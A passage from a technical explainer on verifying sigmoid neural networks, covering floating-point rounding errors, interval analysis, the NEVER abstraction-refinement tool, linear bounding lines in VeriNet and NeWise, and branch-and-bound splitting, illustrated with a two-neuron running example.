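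The trouble arises because x appears twice and is rounded in only one of the two places. The formula 1 / (1 + exp(−a)) uses a only once. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so the addition and the division both preserve monotonicity, and the computed sigmoid is non-decreasing whenever the library's exponential is. A correctly rounded exponential is always non-decreasing, but one that only guarantees a small ulp error may not be, because its results for two neighbouring inputs can be in the wrong order.

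In exp(a) / (1 + exp(a)), the exponential appears twice, and here the computed sigmoid really does decrease. In E4M3:

- At a = 2, the exponential rounds to 7.5, the sum 8.5 rounds to 8, and 7.5/8 is 0.9375.
- At a = 2.25, the exponential rounds to 9, the sum is 10, and 9/10 rounds to 0.875.

This formula gives 0.875 at both a = 1.875 and a = 2.25, so a verifier that evaluates it only at the ends of [1.875, 2.25] returns the single value 0.875 and misses the 0.9375 at a = 2.

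Widening the interval repairs this. The real sigmoid is monotone, and the computed one stays within e of it, so for every input between l and h the computed value lies in

[sigmoid(l) − e, sigmoid(h) + e].

This assumes that the verifier bounds the two exact sigmoid values rigorously, for instance in higher precision with outward rounding. If it instead calls the program's own sigmoid at the endpoints, those values may also be off by up to e, so it has to widen the interval by 2e on each side. In float32, 2e is about 2.4 × 10^−7, which is too small to affect most proofs. In E4M3 it is about 0.25, a quarter of the sigmoid's range. If the computed function is known to be monotone, no widening is necessary, which is a good reason to choose the formula and the library before starting the proof.

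### The recurrence for sigmoid layers

The following derivation extends Murray's recurrence to sigmoid layers. It is not part of the published theory, and its steps have no machine-checked proof.

Consider one neuron. It should receive a, but earlier rounding means that it receives â. The deviation of its output has two parts:

|computed sigmoid(â) − sigmoid(a)| ≤ |computed sigmoid(â) − sigmoid(â)| + |sigmoid(â) − sigmoid(a)|.

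The first part is at most e. The second is at most |â − a|/4, because the slope of the sigmoid is s(1 − s), which peaks at 1/4. For a layer of m neurons, the errors e combine to a vector of length at most e√m. The error in the vector of weighted sums is what the ReLU recurrence already bounds, by α_ℓ D_{ℓ−1} + β_ℓ. So

D_ℓ = ¼(α_ℓ D_{ℓ−1} + β_ℓ) + e√m.

The term β_ℓ contains r_{ℓ−1}, the limit on the length of the incoming vector. Murray computes this limit by multiplying the length of the vector of weighted sums by the activation's Lipschitz constant, which is valid only if the activation maps a zero vector to zero. A sigmoid layer maps a zero vector to one of length √m/2, because sigmoid(0) = 1/2. Since sigmoid outputs lie between 0 and 1, √m is a valid limit for any weights. When the vector of weighted sums has length A < 2√m, the limit √m/2 + A/4 is tighter.

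Bounded outputs also simplify the overflow check on the weighted sums. If the program computes the sigmoid as 1 / (1 + exp(−a)), the result never exceeds 1, even with rounding, so the vector passed to the next layer has length at most √m too. After the first layer, the check therefore doesn't need the deviation bound, and the verifier doesn't have to alternate between the two calculations.

Take the invented network from before, with 784 neurons and ‖W‖ = 2 in each of its three layers, and replace every ReLU by a sigmoid. In float32, with e = 2u, the deviation bounds are:

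| Activation | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.0047 | 0.019 | 0.056 |
| Sigmoid | 0.0012 | 0.0039 | 0.0052 |

Each sigmoid layer here multiplies the incoming error by at most α/4, or about 0.5, so the bound levels off at about 0.0066 however many such layers follow. If ‖W‖ were above 4, errors could grow from layer to layer, but never beyond √m = 28, because the computed and exact outputs both lie between 0 and 1.

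The fresh term e√m is only about 3 × 10^−6 in this example, but it matters more in narrow formats. If the same network adds its products in float32 but stores the weighted sums and evaluates the sigmoids in float16, the sigmoids contribute 0.027 to the first layer's bound and everything else contributes 0.004. Evaluating the sigmoids in float32 and converting the results to float16 would reduce their contribution to about a quarter of that.

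The factor 1/4 applies to absolute errors. In the relative analysis by El Arar and colleagues, the error of each output grows with the condition number of the activation, which for the sigmoid is |a|(1 − s). The condition number is below 0.28 for positive a but close to 20 at a = −20. When a is strongly negative, the output can therefore have a large relative error but a negligible absolute error. For a range property such as y ≤ 0.16, the absolute error is the one that matters.

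The construction that put a value of a million in each hidden neuron also fails with sigmoid layers, because the sigmoid maps the million to 1 and the network no longer classifies correctly. Large weights that cancel within a single weighted sum can still magnify rounding error, and β_ℓ accounts for them through ‖|W|‖.

For the running example, the layer bound tolerates a sigmoid error of up to 0.0051 in float32. The three-step formula has an error of about 1.2 × 10^−7, so the property holds with a great deal to spare. In bfloat16 the limit is 0.0048, and the outcome depends on the implementation. Three separate bfloat16 roundings have a bound of 2u ≈ 0.0078, which is too large. Computing the sigmoid in float32 and rounding once gives about 0.002, which is small enough. (The failed bound doesn't show that the property is false. With about 32,500 bfloat16 numbers in [−1, 1], one could simply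 test them all.)

### Networks on which interval analysis is exact

The rounding effects described so far make verification harder, but one theoretical result is more favorable. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) proved in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* that for any real function on the box [−1, 1]^d, there is a floating-point network that interval analysis can bound exactly. For every smaller box of inputs, the analysis returns the minimum and maximum of the function's rounded values, without the looseness that turned 0.1497 into 0.6119 in the running example.

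Over the reals, such exactness is impossible even for some simple functions, and the corresponding theorem shows only that continuous functions can be approximated arbitrarily closely. Floating point helps because the box contains finitely many inputs.

Their interval analysis rounds to nearest instead of outward. The intervals need to contain the program's results, not the exact ones, so rounding both ends as the program does is enough. The analysis adds the terms of each sum from left to right, so the guarantee applies to that order.

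The activation function has to satisfy three conditions. It must return exactly 0 at some input and a value of moderate size at another, staying between the two for inputs in between. It must have a threshold such that outputs for inputs to the left all lie on one side and outputs for inputs to the right all lie on the other. It must also not change too fast on either side of that threshold. The real sigmoid never returns 0, but the correctly rounded one does for very negative inputs, so it qualifies because of rounding. Hwang and colleagues assume correct rounding because library code mixes arithmetic with bit manipulation and is hard to analyse. They also assume at least five exponent bits, which excludes E4M3 for the sigmoid, although they note that the theorem still holds for ReLU in E4M3.

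The proof uses rounding to build layers that map all inputs below a threshold to one number and all others to another. Combinations of these step functions reproduce the target function value by value. This works even with the identity as the activation, where a network in real arithmetic could compute only a linear map plus a constant.

Every robust classifier on floating-point inputs therefore has a matching network that interval analysis can prove robust. On CIFAR-10, the best provably robust networks reach less than 63% accuracy, while ordinary ones reach more than 99%. The theorem implies that this gap is not due to a basic limit on what provably robust networks can express.

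Hwang and colleagues present an existence result, not a verification algorithm, so it doesn't help with a network that has already been trained. They implemented their construction in Python, but the network it produces grows very quickly with the number of possible inputs. One step sums a subnetwork for every box inside a set of inputs, and a single float32 input between −1 and 1 allows about 2 × 10^18 intervals. For the running example, the theorem guarantees that some other float32 sigmoid network computes the same rounded function and has an exact interval analysis, but the interval bound on the original two-neuron network is still 0.6119.

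## Bounding a sigmoid network with intervals and refining them

The interval bound on the running example is 0.6119 because a single calculation covers all of [−1, 1]. A verifier can start from a coarse bound like this, test whether the violation it allows is real, and compute a finer bound if it isn't. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (Pulina and Tacchella, 2010) introduced this method for sigmoid networks. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018), a survey that Pulina and Tacchella co-wrote, lists that paper as the first on the automated verification of networks with few layers.

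The coarse model is an abstraction, meaning its possible outputs include all of the network's. A violation that appears only in the abstraction is called a spurious counterexample, and tightening the abstraction in response is called refinement.

Pulina and Tacchella consider networks with one hidden layer of m sigmoid neurons and a linear output:

ν(x) = c₁ sigmoid(a₁) + … + c_m sigmoid(a_m) + d,

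where each a_j is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a bias. In the running example, a₁ = 2x, a₂ = x, c₁ = 1, c₂ = −1 and d = 0. They call a network safe if its output stays between two given limits for every input in a box.

### Replacing the curve by steps

They use a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver for the proof. The solver searches for values that satisfy a logical combination of arithmetic constraints, or proves that none exist. As in the earlier VNN-LIB query, the constraints describe a violation of the property.

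Solvers for linear arithmetic can handle the weighted sums, and they can handle a ReLU by considering its two straight pieces separately. A sigmoid has no straight pieces and contains an exponential. As Pulina and Tacchella note, arithmetic with such functions is undecidable, which means no algorithm can answer every question in it.

Their solution relies on the slope of the sigmoid, which never exceeds 1/4. Over an interval of width p, the sigmoid therefore rises by at most p/4. If k is the neuron's input a rounded down to a multiple of p, then

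sigmoid(k) ≤ sigmoid(a) ≤ sigmoid(k) + p/4.

The curve lies inside a row of boxes, each p wide and p/4 high. In each flat tail, where the sigmoid is within p/4 of 0 or 1, one long box is enough. Each box gives the solver a linear constraint of the form "if a is between k and k + p, the neuron's output is between these two constants". For example, with p = 0.5, the abstraction allows any output from 0.7311 to 0.8561 at a = 1, where the true value is 0.7311.

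Every box contains the neuron's true output, and interval multiplication and addition preserve this containment, so the abstract network's output is an interval that contains ν(x). If that interval stays within the limits for every x, so does ν(x), which means the real network is safe whenever the abstract one is.

The same reasoning gives a sufficient bound on p. At a single input, the abstract output is an interval of width (p/4)(|c₁| + … + |c_m|), so the proof is certain to succeed if this width is no larger than the network's margin. In the running example, the width is p/2 and the margin is 0.0103, so any p up to 0.0206 is small enough.

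### The refinement loop

Pulina and Tacchella implemented the method in a tool called NEVER, which repeats these steps:

1. Build the abstract network for the current p.
2. Ask the solver HySAT for an input at which the abstract output breaks a limit. If there is none, report that the network is safe.
3. Otherwise, take the small box of inputs that HySAT returns and run the original network at its midpoint.
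4. If the output breaks a limit there too, report that the network is unsafe.
5. If it doesn't, treat the counterexample as spurious, divide p by a fixed number r, and start again.

The midpoint test can miss a real violation elsewhere in the box. A miss may add rounds, but it can't produce a false proof, because only step 2 can mark a network as safe.

Their experiments start at p = 0.5 with r = 1.1. With these settings, HySAT might first return x = 0.98 for the running example. At this x, the abstraction allows sigmoid(2x) to be as high as 1 and sigmoid(x) as low as 0.6225, so y can be as high as 0.3775. The network returns 0.1494, so the counterexample is spurious. If the solver considers one value of x at a time, the loop proves y ≤ 0.16 in round 31, when p has fallen to 0.0287.

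A smaller p does not tighten every box. At a = 1, reducing p from 0.5 to 0.4545 lowers the upper end from 0.8561 to 0.8264, but also lowers the lower end from 0.7311 to 0.7128, because the steps start in different places. Pulina and Tacchella state that the new interval always lies inside the old one, which is true when p is halved but not when it is divided by 1.1. This error doesn't affect soundness, since the boxes contain the curve for any p.

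NEVER uses *counterexample-triggered* abstraction-refinement, so named to distinguish it from the older *counterexample-guided* kind. A guided method uses the counterexample to decide what to refine. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, for instance, replaces the network with a smaller one and uses spurious counterexamples to guide its adjustments. In NEVER, a spurious counterexample only triggers the next round, which shrinks every box of every neuron regardless of where the problem was. In the running example, the loop also refines the boxes for negative x, where y is never positive and a coarse bound would be enough.

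### Splitting the input into 14 pieces

An alternative is to keep the exact sigmoid, split the range of inputs instead, and refine only the pieces on which the proof fails. On a piece [l, h], interval arithmetic gives the upper bound

y ≤ sigmoid(2h) − sigmoid(l).

On [−1, 1] this is 0.6119, which breaks the limit of 0.16. The midpoint is x = 0, where the network returns 0, so this first counterexample is spurious. Cutting the interval in half gives bounds of 0.2311 on [−1, 0] and 0.3808 on [0, 1], so both halves need another cut. After 13 cuts, every piece has a bound below 0.16:

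| Piece | Bound | Piece | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, −0.5] | 0 | [0.6875, 0.75] | 0.1522 |
| [−0.5, 0] | 0.1225 | [0.75, 0.8125] | 0.1563 |
| [0, 0.25] | 0.1225 | [0.8125, 0.875] | 0.1593 |
| [0.25, 0.375] | 0.1170 | [0.875, 0.90625] | 0.1539 |
| [0.375, 0.5] | 0.1384 | [0.90625, 0.9375] | 0.1548 |
| [0.5, 0.625] | 0.1548 | [0.9375, 0.96875] | 0.1555 |
| [0.625, 0.6875] | 0.1468 | [0.96875, 1] | 0.1559 |

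The 14 pieces cover [−1, 1], so the property holds for the real-arithmetic network. The worst bound, 0.1593, is on [0.8125, 0.875]. Only two pieces cover the left half of the interval. Repeated halving into equal pieces would need 64.

The pieces have to be this small because interval arithmetic still treats the two sigmoids as independent. Since y increases over the interval, its true maximum on a piece is sigmoid(2h) − sigmoid(h). The bound is therefore too high by sigmoid(h) − sigmoid(l), the second sigmoid's rise across the piece. On [0.9375, 1] this excess is 0.0125, which is more than the margin of 0.0103, so the proof fails. It succeeds once the piece is halved, because that roughly halves the excess.

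A tighter limit requires smaller pieces. For the limit of 0.14973852 used earlier, where the margin is only 2 × 10^−8, the piece next to x = 1 would have to be narrower than about 10^−7. Linear bounds need fewer pieces because they keep some of the relationship between the two neurons' values.

Splitting also takes much more computation when a network has many inputs. Halving the range of each of six inputs produces 64 boxes, and an MNIST image has 784 inputs. NEVER's steps avoid this problem because they divide the range of each neuron rather than the input space, but the number of combinations then grows with the number of neurons.

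### The robot arm

Pulina and Tacchella tested NEVER on a network that predicts one coordinate of the end of an industrial robot arm, the PUMA 500, from the angles of its six joints. The network has one hidden layer of three neurons. They trained it in 0.64 seconds on 141 simulated examples, all with coordinates between −0.35 and 0.35 m, the range they considered safe. Its typical error was 0.024 m.

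They then looked for the narrowest range that NEVER could prove the output never leaves:

| Permitted range (m) | Verdict | Rounds | Total time (s) | Time in HySAT (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.350 | unsafe | 8 | 1.95 | 1.01 |
| ±0.450 | unsafe | 9 | 3.15 | 2.10 |
| ±0.550 | unsafe | 12 | 6.87 | 5.66 |
| ±0.575 | safe | 11 | 6.16 | 4.99 |
| ±0.600 | safe | 1 | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| ±0.650 | safe | 1 | 0.80 | 0.13 |

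The narrowest proven range is about 64% wider than the intended one, mostly because of the network itself rather than the abstraction. The "unsafe" verdict at ±0.550 means that for some joint angles the network predicts a position more than 0.55 m from the centre, although its typical error is small and no training example went beyond 0.35 m.

The two cases closest to the network's true range took the most rounds. By the eleventh round, p had fallen to about 0.19. Starting with a much smaller p would have been a mistake, as a test with the easy range of ±0.650 shows:

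| p | Variables in HySAT's encoding | Clauses | Time in HySAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 599 | 2,501 | 0.13 s |
| 0.05 | 5,273 | 29,322 | 30 s |
| 0.005 | 50,774 | 443,400 | about 27 hours |

Using ten times as many steps for each of three neurons allows up to a thousand times as many combinations of steps. The measured time rose by a factor of about 230 for the first reduction and about 3,200 for the second.

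The blog post *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"* raises some fair objections to the case study. The network is tiny, and one could calculate the arm's position from the joint angles without machine learning. A program could also guarantee the output range by clamping, which replaces any value beyond a limit with the limit itself. This works even in floating point, because choosing the smaller of two stored numbers involves no rounding. But clamping doesn't make a bad prediction correct. It also doesn't help with robustness, where the range property concerns differences between scores, because clamping those differences would leave the classifier's answer unchanged.

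### Retraining on spurious counterexamples

Pulina and Tacchella also used the spurious counterexamples to improve the network. They reasoned that an input that violates a bound in the abstraction may also be a weak spot of the network.

They first tried this by hand, starting from the check of ±0.575. For the first spurious counterexample, the simulator gave a true position of 0.17 m, while the network predicted 0.484 m. They added this input to the training data with its true position and trained a new network. For comparison, they trained ten other networks, each with one random input added instead. They then repeated the procedure with a second counterexample.

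| Added to the training data | Proven range with the counterexample | Proven ranges with random inputs |
|---|---|---|
| First input | ±0.400 | ±0.47 to ±0.6 |
| Second input | ±0.355 | ±0.4 to ±0.56 |

Both times, the counterexample did better than every random input. The evidence is thin, because each round compared one retrained network with ten others, and only one application was tested. The first counterexample was "spurious" because its prediction of 0.484 m does not violate the limit of 0.575 that NEVER was checking. But that prediction is far outside the intended range of ±0.35, so it was a real fault by the standard that mattered, and it is not surprising that correcting it helped.

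The true answer isn't usually available, so the automatic version labels each counterexample with the network's own output. NEVER then retrains the network in every round, as well as reducing p. This narrowed the proven range from ±0.575 to ±0.450 in 3.11 seconds. With p fixed at 0.5, the tool took 36 rounds and 59 seconds to reach the same range. By then the added examples were about a quarter the size of the original data, which created a high risk of overfitting.

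Each retraining produces a different network, so the final proof applies only to the last one. Pulina and Tacchella also found cases where adding an example made a previously provable range unprovable, and they had no theoretical explanation for why the method works. The blog post notes that it is hard to imagine using the loop where training takes days, since it trains a network in every round.

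### Larger networks and newer solvers

A follow-up by Pulina and Tacchella (2012), *Challenging SMT Solvers to Verify Neural Networks*, compared the leading SMT solvers of the time on problems of this kind. It also considered more properties, including local ones, which concern only the neighbourhood of a given input. According to Leofante and colleagues, these early methods could handle networks with tens of activation functions, but the encoding hardly scales to the deep networks now in use. They see essentially the same limits in *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues, 2015), which studied a neural controller for balancing a pole on a moving cart.

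HySAT did not actually need the steps. The University of Oldenburg's *HySAT* page describes a solver that also accepts nonlinear constraints with functions such as the exponential. It narrows each variable's interval by working forwards and backwards through the constraints, and splits an interval when it can't make further progress. Grundt, Jurj and colleagues (2022), in *Verification of Sigmoidal Artificial Neural Networks using iSAT*, tested whether a later version of this solver, iSAT, does better with the steps or with the sigmoid itself. They compared three encodings:

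- **Boxes:** steps of width 0.5 between −8 and 8, similar to those of Pulina and Tacchella.
- **Composition:** the formula 1 / (1 + exp(−a)), built from operations that iSAT already supported.
- **Dedicated rule:** a new rule in the solver that narrows intervals using the sigmoid and its inverse directly.

The test networks were 16 controllers that decide whether a train should brake to avoid the one ahead. They had two to five hidden layers and 24 to 500 hidden neurons. Grundt and colleagues ran four queries on each network, with a limit of four hours per query:

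| Encoding | Queries finished, of 64 | Total time, counting timeouts as 4 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated rule | 36 | 4.87 days |
| Composition | 32 | 5.74 days |
| Boxes | 26 | 7.14 days |

In one of the four scenarios, the other two encodings each proved the property for two networks, while the box encoding proved it for none. Grundt and colleagues suspect that the many cases in the step definition make the logical part of the problem harder. However, their comparison does not test the full 2010 method, because they fixed the box width at 0.5 and had no refinement loop, which ruled out any proof that needed finer boxes.

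They stopped using the boxes and tried to prove a harder property, that the controller always brakes when the trains are less than 400 m apart and the rear one is moving at 20 to 80 m/s. The dedicated rule proved this for six of the 16 networks, the largest of which had 200 hidden neurons, while composition proved it for two.

They also trained two MNIST classifiers, with 588 and 1,176 hidden neurons, and checked 20 images with pixel changes of up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each query compared the right digit with one of the nine others, so the two networks required 360 queries in total. The solver proved 119 of them with the dedicated rule and 118 with composition, and the rest timed out. An image counts as robust only if all nine of its queries succeed, so these numbers overstate how many images the solver could certify. Still, both networks are far larger than the three-neuron network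 from 2010.

### What these proofs leave out

Pulina and Tacchella define the network, the boxes and the limits over the real numbers, and their safety argument has no term for rounding. A "safe" verdict from NEVER therefore applies to the network as computed in real arithmetic.

They do not discuss rounding in the verifier either, although it matters for the boxes. The lower edge of each box touches the curve at a = k, so if the tool rounds the constant sigmoid(k) up, the box no longer contains the true value there. Grundt and colleagues deal with this problem through a dedicated rule that rounds its intervals outward, but their constraints still describe a network that computes without rounding.

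The 14-piece proof has the same limitation, since the E4M3 network from the first section exceeds the bound of 0.1593 at x = 0.875.

Rounding enters NEVER's loop in step 3, where the tool tests each counterexample by running the network as a program. A "safe" verdict therefore applies to the real-arithmetic network, but an "unsafe" verdict applies to the program. Suppose the program in step 3 is the E4M3 version of the running example. Any midpoint between about 0.844 and 0.969 rounds to 0.875 or 0.9375, the two inputs at which that program violates the property. If HySAT returns a box with such a midpoint, the loop stops and reports the network unsafe. If HySAT never returns such a box, the loop continues until p is small enough and then reports the same network safe.

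## Tighter linear bounds and refinement guided by counterexamples

The interval proof needed 14 pieces because intervals don't track how the two neurons are related. Many verifiers keep more of this relationship by enclosing each sigmoid between two straight lines. The running example then needs four pieces with a standard choice of lines, and no splitting with the best choice.

### Two lines around a sigmoid

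Suppose a neuron's weighted sum a lies in [l, u]. The verifier looks for two linear functions with

lower(a) ≤ sigmoid(a) ≤ upper(a) for every a in [l, u].

The sigmoid is convex (it bends upwards) for negative a and concave (it bends downwards) for positive a, with its inflection point at a = 0. Where the curve is concave, the chord through its two endpoints never rises above it and no tangent falls below it, so the chord serves as the lower line and a tangent as the upper one. Where the curve is convex, the chord is the upper line and a tangent is the lower one.

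On [1.5, 2], for example, the chord runs from 0.8176 to 0.8808, and the tangent at the midpoint runs from 0.8204 to 0.8835. The two lines are at most 0.003 apart, while the interval for the same neuron is 0.063 wide.

If the range contains the inflection point, the chord may cross the curve. On [−2, 2], both the chord and the tangent at 0 do. A tangent at a positive point can serve as the upper line if it stays above the left half of the curve. Henriksen and Lomuscio show in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search* that it is enough to check that the tangent is no lower than the curve at the left endpoint, l. On [−2, 2], this holds for every tangent point from 0.917 upwards, and the tangent at 0.917 meets the curve at l. The lower line is the mirror image. If the range extends only a little past 0, as in [−2, 0.5], the chord is still a valid upper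 line.

No simple formula gives 0.917, so their verifier, VeriNet, approximates it iteratively. It starts at u, takes the slope of the line from the left endpoint to the current point, and moves to the positive point where the sigmoid has that slope. On [−2, 2], the sequence is 2, 1.068, 0.920, 0.917. Every point in the sequence gives a valid upper line, so VeriNet can stop at any step without losing soundness.

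### Carrying the lines through the network

To bound a weighted sum of sigmoids from above, the verifier uses the upper line of each neuron with a positive weight and the lower line of each neuron with a negative weight. In the running example on [0.75, 1], the tangent at 2x = 1.75 and the chord of the second sigmoid give

- sigmoid(2x) ≤ 0.63123 + 0.25226x
- sigmoid(x) ≥ 0.52354 + 0.20752x

and subtracting them gives

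y ≤ 0.10769 + 0.04474x.

Most of the dependence on x cancels, which could not happen with intervals. The bound reaches its maximum of 0.1524 at x = 1, compared with 0.2016 from interval arithmetic on the same piece.

The whole proof takes four pieces:

| Piece | Upper line on sigmoid(2x) | Lower line on sigmoid(x) | Bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 0] | chord | tangent at x = −0.5 | 0.0050 |
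| [0, 0.5] | tangent at 2x = 0.5 | chord | 0.1175 |
| [0.5, 0.75] | tangent at 2x = 1.25 | chord | 0.1414 |
| [0.75, 1] | tangent at 2x = 1.75 | chord | 0.1524 |

Three pieces are almost enough, since the bound on [0.5, 1] is 0.1611. This exceeds the true maximum by 0.0114, and on [0.75, 1] the excess is only 0.0027. Halving a piece cuts the excess to about a quarter, compared with a half for intervals, because the gap between a curve and its tangent grows with the square of the distance from the point where they touch. For the tight limit of 0.14973852, the piece next to x = 1 could therefore be about 0.0007 wide instead of 10^−7.

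In a deeper network, each neuron's lower and upper lines are functions of the network's inputs. To find the range of a neuron in the next layer, the verifier minimises its lower line and maximises its upper line over the input box. This is easy because the lines are linear, so the sign of each coefficient determines which end of that input's range to use. The new range then determines the lines for the next sigmoid. A loose range in one layer leads to looser lines in the next, so the bounds get looser with depth.

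Most tools bound each neuron's curve with a single line on each side. Several line segments per neuron would follow the curve more closely, but most tools avoid them because the number of constraints would then grow exponentially from layer to layer, according to *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022).

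VeriNet stores even less. For each neuron, it keeps one linear function, computed as if every earlier neuron followed its lower line. It also keeps a number for each earlier neuron, the most that switching to that neuron's upper line could change the result. On [0.75, 1], this gives a bound of 0.1526, slightly worse than 0.1524, but the per-neuron numbers show which neurons make the bound loose.

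### What "tightest" means

Many tangents are valid upper lines, and verifiers choose between them in different ways.

According to Zhang and colleagues, CROWN, the incomplete verifier that Jia and Rinard attacked, uses the tangent at the midpoint of the range as one of its bounding lines. VeriNet chooses the line that minimises the area between the line and the curve. Henriksen and Lomuscio prove that this is the chord whenever the chord is a valid bound, and otherwise the tangent at the midpoint, if that is valid. If neither is valid, the best choice is the tangent through the far endpoint.

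DeepPoly's upper line always passes through the curve at u and its lower line at l, so the bounds are exact at the ends of the input range. NeWise, the tool by Zhang and colleagues, has the same requirement and uses the line that meets it with the smallest area between the line and the curve. They call a line tightest for a neuron if it doesn't overestimate that neuron's output range.

The running example shows how much the choice can matter:

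| Method | Bound on [−1, 1], no splitting | Bound on [0.75, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.6119 | 0.2016 |
| Lines with the smallest area (VeriNet) | 0.2044 | 0.1524 |
| Lines exact at the ends (DeepPoly, NeWise) | 0.2186 | 0.1497 |
| Lines chosen for this output | 0.1507 | 0.1497 |
| True maximum | 0.1497 | 0.1497 |

On the whole interval, VeriNet's lines give a slightly tighter bound than NeWise's. On [0.75, 1], NeWise's bound is exact, because y is largest at x = 1 and the lines touch both sigmoids there. With NeWise's lines, the four pieces would be enough to prove even the limit of 0.14973852.

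The fourth row ignores both criteria and picks the tangent points that give the lowest bound on y. A rounder choice works nearly as well. If the upper line touches sigmoid(2x) at 2x = 1.8, and the lower line on sigmoid(x) passes through the curve's right endpoint, then

y ≤ 0.1437 + 0.0078x for every x in [−1, 1].

This is at most 0.1515, so one pair of lines proves the property without any splitting. The upper line is up to 0.28 too high on the left half of its curve, but its slope nearly matches that of the other line, so x almost cancels out of the difference.

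Zhang and colleagues make the same point with a network that has two inputs and two hidden sigmoids, where the property to prove is that the output is always positive. Smallest-area lines give an output range of [−0.079, 6.073], which includes negative values and so does not prove the property. Tangents at the endpoints give [0.177, 5.817], and lines optimised for the output give [0.307, 5.693]. They therefore define tightness for the network as a whole. A choice of lines is tightest if no other choice gives a higher lower bound or a lower upper bound on any output.

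Finding such lines is practical for networks with one hidden layer, where NeWise searches for the tangent points by gradient descent. With more layers, the choice of lines in one layer changes the ranges in the next, and the optimisation problem becomes non-convex. NeWise then uses its rule for single neurons instead. This rule is provably tightest for the network if no weight after the first layer is negative and, in the first layer, the weights leaving each input all have the same sign. Under these conditions, every neuron reaches its maximum at the same input, so lines that are exact at the ends of each neuron's range add no error at that input. The running example doesn't meet these conditions because its output weights are 1 and −1.

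To compare the rules fairly, they implemented all of them in Python and measured the average certified radius on up to 100 images per network:

- **22 networks with non-negative weights:** NeWise's radius was larger than VeriNet's on every network, by 3% to 61%.
- **11 convolutional networks with mixed weights:** NeWise's radius was again always larger, by 0.6% to 35%.
- **9 fully connected networks with mixed weights:** NeWise's radius was always smaller than VeriNet's, by 7% to 12%.

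The first result confirms the theorem, but such networks are rare and less accurate, at around 40% on CIFAR-10. The paper's headline improvement of 251.28% is in the standard deviation of the radii on one tanh network, not their average. For an ordinary fully connected sigmoid network, VeriNet's rule looks like the better default, although Zhang and colleagues say that only testing can show which rule works best on a given network.

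### Splitting a neuron's range

Whatever the rule, a single pass of linear bounds either proves the property or it doesn't, and more computing time won't change the answer. Splitting the input would help, but it is impractical for networks with many inputs, so VeriNet splits the ranges of individual neurons instead. Its loop for a classifier has five steps:

1. Carry the lines through the network.
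2. For each wrong class, ask a linear-programming solver whether the bounds allow that class to win anywhere in the region. If the answer is always no, report that the network is safe.
3. Run the network on each input that the solver returned. If the network misclassifies one, report that it is unsafe.
4. If all of these inputs are spurious counterexamples, search from each of them by gradient descent for a real one.
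5. If the search finds nothing, split one neuron's range in two and repeat the loop on both branches.

VeriNet splits the neuron whose lines contribute most to the uncertainty in the output, and it identifies that neuron from the numbers it stored during the first step. In the running example on [−1, 1], the two lines are 0.055 apart for the first neuron and 0.009 apart for the second. Only the first gap raises the upper bound on y, so VeriNet splits the first neuron.

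VeriNet splits a sigmoid's input interval where the output is halfway between its values at the two ends. This point is 0 on [−2, 2] and about 0.80 on [0, 2]. Splitting only the first neuron this way, with the second neuron's original lines unchanged, proves the property in four branches, with cuts at x = 0, 0.40 and 0.65 and a worst bound of 0.1552.

In a network with many inputs, a split adds one linear constraint on the inputs and otherwise leaves the input box unchanged, so the method can work on images. The number of branches can still double with each round of splits.

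Splitting a ReLU once at 0 removes its error, so VeriNet is complete for ReLU networks, with at most 2^N branches for N neurons. A sigmoid's error shrinks with every split but never reaches zero, and Henriksen and Lomuscio claim only soundness for sigmoid networks. If VeriNet runs out of floating-point precision before it finds an answer, it reports "underflow".

They tested VeriNet on sigmoid and tanh networks with 3,000 hidden neurons, trained on MNIST. It proved noticeably more cases than DeepPoly, which they attribute mainly to the choice of bounding lines. Their other main result is for fully connected ReLU networks, where the gradient search found every unsafe case in under a second.

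Other leading tools were slower to add splitting for sigmoids. On the sigmoid benchmarks of VNN-COMP 2021, α,β-CROWN, a successor to CROWN, never used up its five minutes, even on cases it failed to solve. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, infer that it had no way to continue once its first set of lines had failed. (They say the same of VeriNet, but Henriksen and Lomuscio's paper does describe splitting for sigmoid neurons.)

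*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GenBaB, which lets α,β-CROWN continue by splitting the problem and bounding each part. GenBaB extends this method, called branch and bound, from ReLU to other nonlinear functions. It chooses which neuron to split by using the existing linear bounds to estimate how much each possible split would help, which takes much less computation than trying them all. It then looks up a split point that it optimised in advance for that function and range.

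The running example shows why the split point matters. With smallest-area lines, cutting [0, 1] at 0.5 leaves a right-hand piece that has a bound of 0.1611 and must be cut again. Cutting at 0.55 gives bounds of 0.1276 and 0.1588, and the proof is complete with three pieces instead of four.

GenBaB also handles computations that are not ordinary networks, such as power-flow problems in electricity grids. It is part of the version of α,β-CROWN that Shi and colleagues describe as the winner of VNN-COMP 2023 and 2024. The competition covers many kinds of network, so winning it is only weak evidence of how well GenBaB verifies sigmoid networks.

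### Cutting off a counterexample with two segments

Wu and colleagues' method keeps the region whole and adds detail to the abstraction only where a spurious counterexample shows it is needed. It is therefore counterexample-guided, unlike NEVER.

A spurious counterexample gives each neuron an input p and an output q. For at least one neuron, q differs from sigmoid(p). The method adds a new bound for that neuron, made of two line segments that meet on the curve at p:

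h(a) = sigmoid(p) + β(a − p) for a ≤ p, and sigmoid(p) + γ(a − p) for a > p.

The line h becomes an additional upper bound if q is too high and an additional lower bound if q is too low. Its slopes β and γ must keep it above the whole curve in the first case and below it in the second. Wu and colleagues prove that such slopes always exist and give a rule for choosing them for each position of p relative to the inflection point. Where the curvature allows, a segment of h follows a tangent or a chord. Elsewhere, it has a smaller slope so that it doesn't cross the curve.

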